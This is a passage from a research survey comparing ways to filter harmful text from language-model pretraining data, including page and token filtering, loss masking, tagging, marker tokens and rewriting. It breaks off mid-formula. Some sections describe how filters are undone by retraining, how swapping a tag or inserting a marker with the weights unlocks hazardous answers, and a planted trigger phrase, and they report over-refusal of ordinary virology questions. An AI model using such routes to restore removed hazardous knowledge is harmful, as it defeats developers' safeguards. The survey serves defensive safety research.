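The main objection to discarding pages is that it removes so much harmless text. The filter in Deep Ignorance worked, but it was very imprecise. On test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on the web was probably lower. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier on the flagged documents at a threshold of 0.5, it confirmed only about one in nine of them, or 0.94% of the main training documents.

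For the results in the table, the team set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so low that even documents with low scores were removed. The team also had to split long documents into chunks, and it applied an any-hit rule, discarding the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. The documents lost this way included a report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

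Defenders of page removal can answer that developers can replace these documents. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool, so their filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents in the main phase. In the final phase, they replaced removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same. Scores on general tests fell only slightly. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the model filtered with only the blocklist scored 43.2%, and the model filtered with the classifier in the final phase scored 44.8%.

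The web is large enough to replace a few per cent of a corpus when the lost pages resemble many others. It is less able to replace rare kinds of page, which a hate filter removes when it mistakes reporting for abuse. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, GPT-4o labels 0.3% of FineWeb's pages as toxic in the category of hate and violence, and 3.5% as topical, meaning that they report on or discuss the subject. In a million pages, that makes 3,000 toxic pages and 35,000 topical ones. A filter with HarmFormer's recall of 0.44 would catch about 1,300 of the toxic pages. If it also mistook one topical page in twenty for toxic, it would discard 1,750 pages of journalism, history and argument against hatred. Adding more recipes and match reports would restore the number of tokens, but would not replace what those pages could have taught a model about racism.

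For dangerous knowledge, developers have another way to limit the loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes that a company offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The company could make the second model by training the filtered one on the removed material, instead of training a new one from scratch. This might suit virology, where relatively few people need the detail, but it would not help with court reporting, which is useful to everyone.

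## The case for removing only the harmful passage

Training adjusts a model one token at a time, so a filter can in principle work token by token. People who favor removing only the harmful passage argue that models pick up abilities from short stretches of text in otherwise unrelated pages. If they are right, a page-level filter must either discard many pages because of a few lines in each or keep the harmful lines. A filter that removes only those lines could catch as much harmful text and lose less clean text.

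Neil Rathi and Alec Radford make this case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. One of their examples is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI trained it on English pages, but it learned basic French because some of those pages contained scraps of French, such as a phrase quoted by an English speaker. Removing French pages would have done little to prevent this, because the French was inside English ones. Rathi and Radford also cite a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated the influence of single tokens, meaning how much a model's output would change if a developer added or removed them from the training text. The estimates varied greatly within one document.

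Medical text in FineWeb-Edu is scattered in a similar way. Rathi and Radford found no medical tokens on about 23% of its pages. On 37% of pages, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical, and the remaining 40% or so had a smaller share. One page in their data, about growing vegetables without soil, mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. Their page classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical.

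### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain. They counted diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health, childcare or everyday mentions of body parts. Biology was the most important retain domain because it is the closest to medicine. A filter that removes medicine but ruins biology would probably also ruin useful science if it targeted weapons research.

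The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. In early experiments they tried ordinary FineWeb, but even the 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests, so they had little medical knowledge for filtering to reduce.

### Labelling single tokens

Labels for single tokens are harder to find than labels for whole pages. Rathi and Radford derived theirs from the internal representations of another language model. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, most of which mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few components, called features, out of many thousands. A person can often say what the tokens that activate a feature have in common. For example, one feature might respond to references to health, and another to data about a particular drug.

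The team started from about 16,000 existing features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified each description as medical or not. After the team discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four standard deviations above average. The team then added any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this step until the labels stopped changing. This extends the labels from keywords to phrases, so a filter can remove all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

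Running Gemma over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a classifier that needs less, using 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of their combined output. Reading in both directions helps because "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program, and the words that show which is meant may come later.

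By the usual rule of thumb, processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Scoring a corpus with this classifier would therefore take about 8% as much compute as training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it, but only 0.2% as much as training a 70-billion-parameter model.

The token classifier reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.894 on FineWeb-Edu. A page classifier built from the same pair of models, using Claude's labels for whole pages, scored 0.941. The two classifiers had different tasks and labels, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but any advantage of token filtering is unlikely to come from a more accurate classifier. Removing a page also removes all the clean text on it, even when the page classifier is right to flag it.

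### Masking and hiding

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering a flagged token. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but drops its term from the loss, so training does not make it more probable. The second method, which they call removal, also drops the term but replaces the token with a placeholder.

If the classifier flags "have the catheter removed" in the sentence "She went to have the catheter removed, then bought bread", masking still gives the model those words as input when it learns to predict "then bought bread". The model can therefore learn something about them as context, as the next section explains. Removal replaces the flagged words with placeholders, which hides them completely but makes the text less coherent. Dolma's sentence filter instead deletes the flagged text without marking the gap.

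### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford compared page filtering with token filtering by training 521-million-parameter models at many different thresholds, which filtered out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on medical papers and on biology papers. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology text.

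They also estimated how much computing power the filter wastes for someone who wants a medical model. They calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal, this was less than 1/7,000 of the compute used to train it. For page filtering, it was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

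The figure of 7,000 is probably less certain than the figure of 30. Training compute in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 as much as the largest. A slowdown of 7,000 is outside that range, so it probably depends on extending the curve to models smaller than the team trained for the comparison.

Loss on medical text also makes filtering look more effective than it is, since the filter acts on that text directly. Rathi and Radford therefore gave their largest models multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. All the filtered models scored close to chance. On the US exam and the medical parts of MMLU, the models trained with token filtering scored lower than the one trained with page filtering. Scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in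 other sciences or the humanities.

The difference was larger when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, token filtering cut the rate of correct answers tenfold by one figure in the paper and up to twentyfold by another, while page filtering had a milder effect. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the page-filtered model gave a muddled answer about contaminated food. The model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one trained with removal described botulism as a kind of cell growth.

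When the team waited until 40% of the way through training to begin masking, the filter was about a tenth as effective. A developer who filters only the last part of the training data to save money would lose much of the benefit.

### How easily further training undoes the filter

To test how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, Rathi and Radford trained their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they also applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a chosen subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the page-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to reach that level, the model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with removal needed 13 times as many. Removal therefore took almost nine times as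 many tokens to undo as page filtering, and masking took twice as many.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently reran the comparison in *DETER*. They also removed medicine from FineWeb-Edu, and used the removal variant of token filtering as a baseline for their own method. The table shows how much worse each filtered model was than the unfiltered model at predicting the correct answers to medical and biology questions, measured by the increase in loss. The last column shows the amount of medical text the token-filtered model needed to catch up, as a multiple of the amount the page-filtered model needed.

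| Parameters | Medicine, page filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, page filter | Biology, token filter | Text needed to undo, token ÷ page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 | 1.26 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 | 1.51 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 | 1.50 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 | 2.16 |

Token filtering was again harder to undo, but only by a factor of 1.26 to 2.16. The slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 are much further apart because they were measured before any further training and express a difference in loss as a difference in compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. If, for illustration, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 10%, a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a loss about 17% higher, and a slowdown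 of 7,000 to a loss about 50% higher. A model already trained on English can close either gap with little medical text.

The appropriate comparison for 2.16 is the factor of almost nine at 1.8 billion parameters. Part of the remaining difference may come from model size, since the advantage grew with size in the rerun and Glarou and Jaggi stopped at about 1 billion parameters. They also used a more thorough page filter, which removed 99% of medical pages at a precision of only 0.45. Rathi and Radford set their threshold to maximise F1, and a threshold chosen that way would have left 15% of medical pages in Glarou and Jaggi's corpus. The two teams also built different classifiers and used different optimisers, and the rerun included only one pretraining run per model.

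The rerun gives less support to the claim that token filtering does less damage to neighbouring subjects. At all four sizes, token filtering damaged biology more than page filtering did. It also removed much more medicine, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, which compared models at equal medical loss. But under both methods the medical loss rose about three to four times as much as the biology loss, and this ratio was nearly the same for both methods at each size, which suggests that on these questions the token filter is stronger rather than more precise.

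All these models were easy to retrain by the measure both teams used. The largest token-filtered model in the rerun caught up after 230,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as two novels, and the page-filtered one after 100,000. However, a model can predict medical papers well without knowing medicine. When the 521-million-parameter models caught up on the papers, their loss on medical questions was still higher than the unfiltered model's, by 2.34 for the token-filtered model and 1.54 for the page-filtered one.

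Glarou and Jaggi's own method filters out medical pages and also, at regular intervals during pretraining, trains the model to assign lower probability to some of the removed pages. In their largest model, undoing the combination took 20 times as much text as undoing page filtering alone. In smaller models, they also tried applying this training only to the medical tokens on those pages, which generally did less harm to the models' knowledge of biology but made the result easier to undo.

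### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer who removes dangerous knowledge still wants the model to refuse questions about it instead of inventing an answer. Recognising those questions might require knowing the subject. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to give one-sentence refusals to health questions and to answer ordinary requests from a general set of instructions, then tried new examples of both.

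The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The page-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, but this weakness depends partly on the form of the refusal. When the team trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the page-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and came close to the unfiltered model on health questions.

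Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model learns to refuse when a prompt contains words it has hardly been trained on. This signal would be easy to detect but crude. In a further test on small models, token filtering made the models worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, though they could still distinguish both from non-medical text. A developer could probably not use this signal to make a model refuse questions about one filtered subject but answer questions about another.

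Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found that retaining more hazardous knowledge helped models confine their refusals to hazardous questions. They trained existing models to refuse hazardous biology questions, and also taught them the answers behind a special marker that users of the finished model never receive. One experiment varied the share of correct answers from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, the rank correlation between retained hazardous knowledge and the precision of refusals was 0.54.

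The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Lee and colleagues did not test token filtering. Their test was also harder, because their harmless questions were about virology, which overlaps with the hazardous material. Rathi and Radford used general requests with the medical ones removed. Their experiment shows that a token-filtered model can learn to tell medical requests from everyday ones, but they did not check whether it would still answer questions about biology.

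### Poor labels

Labels for real dangers will probably be less accurate than those for medicine. Rathi and Radford simulated this by flipping some of their classifier's decisions at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective, but once errors were common, adding more mattered less.

Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with much of the other text, and a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. But the model performs worse in every subject, and the filter loses much of the precision that was the reason for filtering tokens.

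The team had Claude label whole sentences or whole pages, gave each token the label of its sentence or page, and trained token classifiers on these coarse labels. Surprisingly, the classifiers still learned to pick out medical tokens. Filters built from them were only slightly worse than those based on finer labels, although the gap widened as the models grew.

Token classifiers also learned better than page classifiers from a weaker model's labels. The team trained a small classifier, used its labels to train a larger one, and tested both. The larger classifier did better than the small one on tokens but worse on pages. A developer who has no reliable labels for a subject could therefore start with rough ones and expect a token classifier to improve on them.

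### From medicine to toxicity

Much of the vocabulary of medicine is specific to it, so if a filter hides "catheter" wherever it occurs in a medical context, the model rarely sees the word at all. Toxicity, by contrast, is mostly a way of using ordinary words, so removing a toxic sentence still leaves the model with every word it needs to write that sentence. For example, a sentence saying that some group of people are vermin and should go back where they came from uses only words that also appear in articles about pest control and train journeys.

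Rathi and Radford make a similar distinction to explain why their refusal results differ from earlier findings on toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model trained without medical text only has to notice unfamiliar tokens, whereas one trained without abusive text has seen the same tokens in harmless contexts. They nevertheless expect their results to extend to filtering for a model's character and tendencies, which they did not test.

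A filter that reads context can remove one use of an ordinary word and keep another, so the objection is not conclusive. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about low temperatures. They had kept the everyday meaning of "cold" and lost the medical one. A filter might likewise remove "vermin" where it is used as abuse and keep it where it refers to rats. But the medical sense of "cold" appears with other medical words that help a classifier find it, while abuse can occur in text on any subject.

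Toxic tokens are also harder to identify. In "people like you shouldn't be allowed to vote", no single word is offensive, and hiding only "people like you" would leave a strange fragment. The sentence or the whole comment seems a more sensible unit, and the results with coarse labels suggest that a classifier could learn from labels at that level. In the trial report, such a filter would need to remove the two abusive comments but keep the sentence in which the reporter quotes the defendant. A filter for medical knowledge does not need to treat a quoted diagnosis differently from any other.

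No published experiment seems to compare page-level and span-level filtering directly on toxic text, so the objection remains untested. Earlier toxicity studies each used one unit. The filter in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) excluded whole documents, while the one in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) worked on samples of 2,000 tokens, which can be shorter than a long page but are much longer than a comment. More broadly, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how well filtering works for different kinds of harm, especially where dangerous and useful abilities overlap, as in hacking and cyberdefence.

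The closest thing to a direct test is a data-quality experiment in *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), which trained 530-million-parameter models on versions of the same web crawl cleaned in different ways. One version used a standard set of page-level rules, including C4's bad-word rule. It kept 23.4 billion tokens, and training on it gave an average benchmark score of 44.24. The final version dropped the bad-word rule and removed more clutter line by line. It kept 27.2 billion tokens, 16% more, and training on it gave an average score of 45.45.

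Gowtham and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to dropping the bad-word rule and cleaning lines instead. But they changed several rules at once, and they did not measure how toxic the models were. Their line rules target cookie notices, menus and similar clutter, not slurs or abuse, so abusive text stays in the corpus unless another rule catches it. The experiment suggests that discarding fewer pages can help general ability, but it doesn't test whether removing toxic lines works as well as removing toxic pages. The pipeline also still discards a page if cleaning removes more than 5% of its words.

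## Keeping a harmful passage without training the model to write it

A model that has read abusive comments and people's replies to them might be better at recognising abuse. A developer may therefore want a model to read an abusive comment as context for the replies without learning to write such comments. Some methods aim to do this by keeping the passage in the corpus and either leaving its tokens out of the loss or attaching a marker to it.

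### The two roles of a token

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, distinguish a token's target role, in which the model learns to predict it, from its context role, in which the model uses it to predict later tokens. Both roles are present in the formula for the pretraining loss. The token wₜ is the target in one term of the sum and part of the context in the terms that follow. Loss masking removes only the target role:

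L_mask = −(1/T) · Σₜ (1 − mₜ) · log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 if the filter flagged the token at position t and 0 if it did not. A flagged token has no term of its own, but it still stands to the right of the bar in later terms. When training lowers those terms, it also adjusts how the model represents the flagged token internally. The model can therefore learn what an insult implies about the text that follows, while nothing in the loss rewards it for writing the insult.

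A model learns from a masked passage only if unflagged text follows it. Masking an entire page has the same effect as discarding it, because no terms are left in the loss. In the trial report, masking an abusive comment differs from deleting it only if other comments follow.

Developers already use this kind of loss in post-training. The model usually learns to predict only the assistant's reply, with the user's message as context (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026, *Unmasking the Secret Code*).

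Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, demonstrated both roles with a small GPT-2 model. They trained it on Enron emails after adding an invented signature to 100 of them. Given the first line of the signature, the model completed it in all 100 samples after ordinary training and in none after training with the signature masked. They also planted a three-word trigger phrase in 100 emails and a fixed "watermark" sentence at the end of each. With the trigger masked, the model never produced the phrase unprompted, but it still learned to use the phrase as context. When a prompt contained the phrase, the model added the watermark in 89% of samples, compared with 75% without masking.

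Masking may not always prevent a model from learning the words. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on German hospital records in which people's names appeared only in the input. Afterwards, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was better at predicting those names. When prompted with the preceding text and a name's first letter, it reproduced names 91 times, up from 25, though still only 15 different ones. But for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the count fell from 83 to 48. Some of the change in the smaller model may come from greater familiarity with hospital records.

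A filter can also flag a comment but miss a reply that quotes it. Experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that keeping the flagged comment in the input could then help. They trained models to output records containing secret four-digit codes. When the code was also in the input, the models learned to copy it and often could not recall it once it was removed, even after many repetitions. Recall could become reliable if the code was hidden from the input during training. Similarly, a model given the original comment may learn to copy the quotation from it, while a model trained without the comment has to learn the quoted words themselves. The effect could be weaker for abuse, because an insult is much easier to guess than a random code.

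### SLUNG

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, applied this idea to toxic text. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), uses a classifier to label spans as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens there are two variants:

- Masked SLUNG sets their loss to zero.
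- Unlikelihood SLUNG gives them a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token.

Suppose the model gives a slur a probability of 0.3. Training lowers the ordinary loss, which is 1.20, by making the slur more probable, and lowers the unlikelihood penalty, which is 0.36, by making it less probable. Both variants leave the slur visible as context.

Training a model from scratch would have cost too much, so Wang and colleagues repeated only the last 4 billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, an open model trained on Dolma. They replaced about 5% of those tokens with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter, and sorted the 212 million Reddit tokens with Dolma's sentence classifier. Sentences scoring below 0.0001 counted as not toxic (97 million tokens), those above 0.99 as definitely toxic (34 million), and the rest as possibly toxic (81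 million).

The table shows how each model treated the three groups, and its perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit text, where lower is better.

| Model | Not toxic | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
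| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalised | 17.91 |

To measure generation, the team had each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test of toxic output, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. To measure understanding, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal representation of a comment as input. They used 8,000 news-site comments labelled toxic or not for training and another 2,000 for testing. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

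The toxic baseline wrote by far the most toxic text. The original OLMo wrote the least, but the probe did worst on its representations. Both SLUNG models scored higher on the probe than the toxic baseline and wrote much less toxic text. One possible reason is that training shapes the representation of a masked word only to help predict what comes after it. The advantage remained after the team trained all the models to follow instructions. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, more toxic text improved masked SLUNG's probe scores. It also made the model's output somewhat more toxic, but much less than ordinary training did.

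"Understand" has a narrow meaning here, because a probe can find information that the model does not use. These scores therefore don't show that the model would identify abuse when asked or respond to it sensibly. The team did not test whether users could prompt the models to write abuse, and lists resistance to such attempts as future work.

Wang and colleagues' first two models come close to a comparison of page-level and span-level filtering, although that was not the study's aim. The original OLMo was trained on none of the flagged documents, while the low-risk baseline was trained on them with every doubtful sentence deleted. The remaining sentences helped the model predict harmless Reddit text but did not help the probe recognise toxicity. Masking the doubtful sentences instead of deleting them gave the same benefit on harmless text and also helped the probe. In documents that had failed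 a toxicity filter, only 16% of the tokens were in definitely toxic sentences, and 46% were in sentences that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. Web pages may differ from Reddit posts, and the classifier makes mistakes, but discarding such documents whole clearly removes a lot of ordinary text.

The unlikelihood variant is riskier because it trains the model against any harmless words that the classifier flags by mistake. Wang and colleagues found that also penalising the possibly toxic group slightly harmed the model, so they penalised only the definitely toxic group. Even so, the resulting model predicted harmless Reddit text less well than the other models whose training data included Reddit.

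The team also ran a test with exact labels. They trained OLMo on short texts about fictional authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. When asked about the authors, a model trained in the ordinary way used a name in 34.3% of its answers, compared with 4.1% for the masked model and 1.5% for the unlikelihood model. The share of fully correct answers fell from 28.2% to 20.8% with masking and 22.3% with unlikelihood training. These two models still learned facts about the authors, whom they rarely named and instead called "he" or "she", but they learned fewer facts than the ordinary model. Invented names are an easy case because they appear nowhere else in the training data, whereas many insults are made up of ordinary words that do.

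### Tags for good and bad text

A developer can also leave the loss unchanged and label the training text, a method called conditional training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" tag before every sentence, depending on a toxicity classifier's score. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence, each after its own tag, and the developer then starts every prompt with the "good" tag.

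Korbak and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity of the models' text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with tags. The same classifier assigned the tags and scored the results, so abuse that it cannot detect would not show up in either figure. The tagged model was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Discarding documents with a high average toxicity and applying an unlikelihood penalty each made the output much less toxic too, but both reduced accuracy on that test.

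Earlier work had usually tagged whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that tagging single sentences or lines worked substantially better. A single tag for the trial report would cover both the reporter's text and the abusive comments.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* used longer samples of 2,000 tokens and put a plain sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before many of them. When prompts began with such a sentence, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell by 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, which leaves less than filtering achieved. Most of the benefit thus depended on the developer supplying the right words at the time of use. (Longer notes written into pages, which explain what is wrong with a passage, are a separate method.)

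Wang and colleagues point out a weakness in tagging, which is that the model does learn to write toxic text and only the tag keeps it from doing so. Anyone who can download the model can replace the "good" tag with the "bad" one.

### Token Inoculation

The refusal experiments by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, used Token Inoculation, in which the marker is a new token with no prior meaning. They applied the marker during continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on an existing model.

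The team trained on 5,000 papers from a collection of hazardous biology and 10,000 encyclopedia texts. They scored how much closer the wording of each sentence in the papers was to laboratory manipulation, such as gene editing, than to clinical medicine, and placed the marker before the highest-scoring 40.5%. A paper on a common virus could therefore have a marked sentence between two unmarked ones about patients. They left the marker out of the loss, so the model never learns to produce it.

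In the next stage, the model learned to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the marker preceded the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions without it. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The general score averages the biology, virology and non-technical parts of MMLU.

| Training | Accuracy on hazardous questions | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7 |
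| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 22.9% | 72.7 |

Accuracy can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. Refusal training alone suppressed more hazardous answers, but it also made the model refuse many harmless questions. The marks in pretraining contributed a good deal, since accuracy on hazardous questions fell only to 36.9% when the team used the marker in the second stage alone.

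The effect on general scores varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1-8B's score fell from 71.9 to 56.2, while Phi-4-14B's rose slightly. Performance on harmless questions close to the hazardous subject also suffered. When Qwen2.5-14B had to write its own answers, it refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48% after refusal training alone.

The method depends on users reaching the model only through the provider's service, where only the provider can put the marker at the start of a reply. Typing the marker into a question does not help a user, since the model refused slightly more often in that case. But when the provider starts the reply with the marker, accuracy on hazardous questions returns to 80.4%. Someone with the model's weights could do the same, so Token Inoculation does not protect a model that anyone can download.

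A model can also associate bad behaviour with features of the training prompts other than the marker. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belonged to a context named by a new token, then trained it on harmful financial, medical and sporting advice within that context. Outside the context, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not learned what the token meant. Some of the behaviour returned when prompts merely resembled the training prompts. The method also did not work reliably on models with 30 or 550 billion parameters. A plain-language instruction that asked for harmful advice during training, and was absent afterwards, reduced harmful advice further.

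### Masking against marking

Yuan and colleagues compared masking with marking at the same positions. They corrupted about a tenth of the tokens in ordinary web text, so they knew which tokens were bad without a classifier. They measured damage as the increase in loss on clean text, relative to a model trained without corruption.

The first experiment tested a word's two roles, as target and as context, separately by putting a wrong word only in the target, only in the context, or in both. It used two kinds of wrong word. A random replacement could turn "The court adjourned until Monday" into "The court banana until Monday". A predictable replacement, chosen with the help of a small language model, might give "The court ruled until Monday", which seems fine up to the word "until".

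Random and predictable wrong words did similar damage when they served as both targets and context. Random words did more damage as targets, because the model had to learn to predict words unrelated to the preceding text. Predictable words did more damage as context. A nonsense word is presumably easy to ignore, while a plausible one misleads the model about what comes next. Further tests supported this explanation. Making a wrong word fit the preceding text better increased its damage as context only if the word did not fit the text that followed.

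To compare the remedies, the team used predictable replacements as both context and prediction targets. One remedy masked the loss at every corrupted position. The other kept the loss and attached a learned flag to each token when the model read it as context. On clean test text, every token had the flag set to "reliable".

| Remedy | Damage recovered, GPT-2 | Damage recovered, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
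| Masking the loss | −13% | −0.3% |
| Flagging the input | 39% | 41% |
| Flagging random positions | −1% | Not tested |

Masking undid none of the damage and made GPT-2 slightly worse. It removed about a tenth of all training targets and left every wrong word in the context, where this kind of corruption does most of its harm. Flagging the wrong words helped by letting the model treat them differently when predicting what followed. Random flags did not help, so the benefit depended on the flags marking the wrong words.

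These results apply to harmful passages only by analogy. The corrupted words were mistakes that made the following text harder to predict, whereas an abusive comment is something a person wrote and the replies answer, so as context it should usually help prediction. Yuan and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted clean text, and did not test whether masking stopped the models from writing the masked words. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Kosireddy and Lucas, in which masking worked, are more relevant to a developer who wants a model that doesn't produce slurs.

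Masked text still serves as context for predicting what follows, and this point does carry over. Suppose a reader's comment under the trial report is a racist insult, and the next reader writes "Exactly, someone had to say it." A sentence classifier would probably flag the first comment and miss the second. If only the insult is masked, the model still learns that agreement is a likely response to it. A flag on the insult could help the model confine that lesson to flagged text, but the experiment with wrong words doesn't show that it would.

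Deleting the insult without leaving a gap, as in Dolma, puts the reply "Exactly, someone had to say it" right after the news story or an unrelated comment. The model then learns to predict the reply from text that did not prompt it, which resembles the misleading context in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. A placeholder would at least show that something is missing.

### Choosing between deleting, masking and marking

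For weapon-making instructions, the safest of these choices is to delete the passage or replace it with a placeholder. The model should not learn to use such knowledge even as context, and Rathi and Radford found that models trained with masking were easier to retrain on a filtered subject than models that never saw the flagged tokens. Marking is meant to preserve the knowledge, so it suits only a provider who keeps the weights private and wants some trusted users to have access to that knowledge.

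For abuse in an otherwise useful page, masking seems the best default. It avoids directly training the model to write the passage, leaves the surrounding conversation intact and doesn't require a tag when the model is used. It also does less harm when the classifier is wrong. If the filter flags a sentence in a trial report that quotes the defendant's slur, deleting the sentence removes the report's central fact. Masking lets the model read the sentence and learn to predict the rest of the report from it. A "bad" tag would also keep the sentence, but it would teach the model to associate court reporting with abuse.

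The evidence for this preference is thin, resting mainly on one 1-billion-parameter model that saw masked toxic text only at the end of pretraining. A developer could also combine the two methods by masking the loss on an abusive comment and flagging the comment as context, which would address its roles as both training target and context. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tried this.

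## Rewriting or annotating harmful text

A developer can reword a harmful passage or add an explanation to it instead of deleting, masking or marking it. People who favour this think that harmful pages often hold information worth saving, and that a model can learn the facts without learning the author's attitude.

The argument applies best where text is scarce. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. They point out that a developer who uses the open web can discard everything toxic and still have enough text, but much less historical text exists in digital form. They therefore add a content warning to mildly toxic texts and use Llama 3.1 to rewrite the most toxic ones.

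A program that rewrites toxic spans might replace the slur quoted in the trial report with "a racist insult" and tone down the two abusive comments. A program that rewrites whole pages might turn the report and its comments into a classroom discussion of racist crime. A program that adds commentary would keep the original text and insert a note, for instance that two readers had repeated the defendant's abuse.

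### Rewriting toxic spans

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrite toxic text with a pipeline called Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD). The pipeline finds toxic words during the rewriting, by comparing two language models, rather than in a separate step that marks where each toxic span begins and ends.

The team first fine-tuned a small model on hate speech, so that it readily predicts hateful words. A larger model then receives the original text with an instruction to rewrite it harmlessly and keep its meaning. Before the larger model writes each token, the pipeline measures the distance δ between the two models' predictions and computes

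α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

which is 0 when the predictions are identical and approaches 1 as they diverge. The pipeline lowers the scores of the tokens that the hate-trained model favours most strongly compared with the larger model. The value of α sets how many tokens it suppresses and how strongly, so it changes little where the two models agree.

The pipeline produces several versions of each text and keeps the one with the highest value of

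λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

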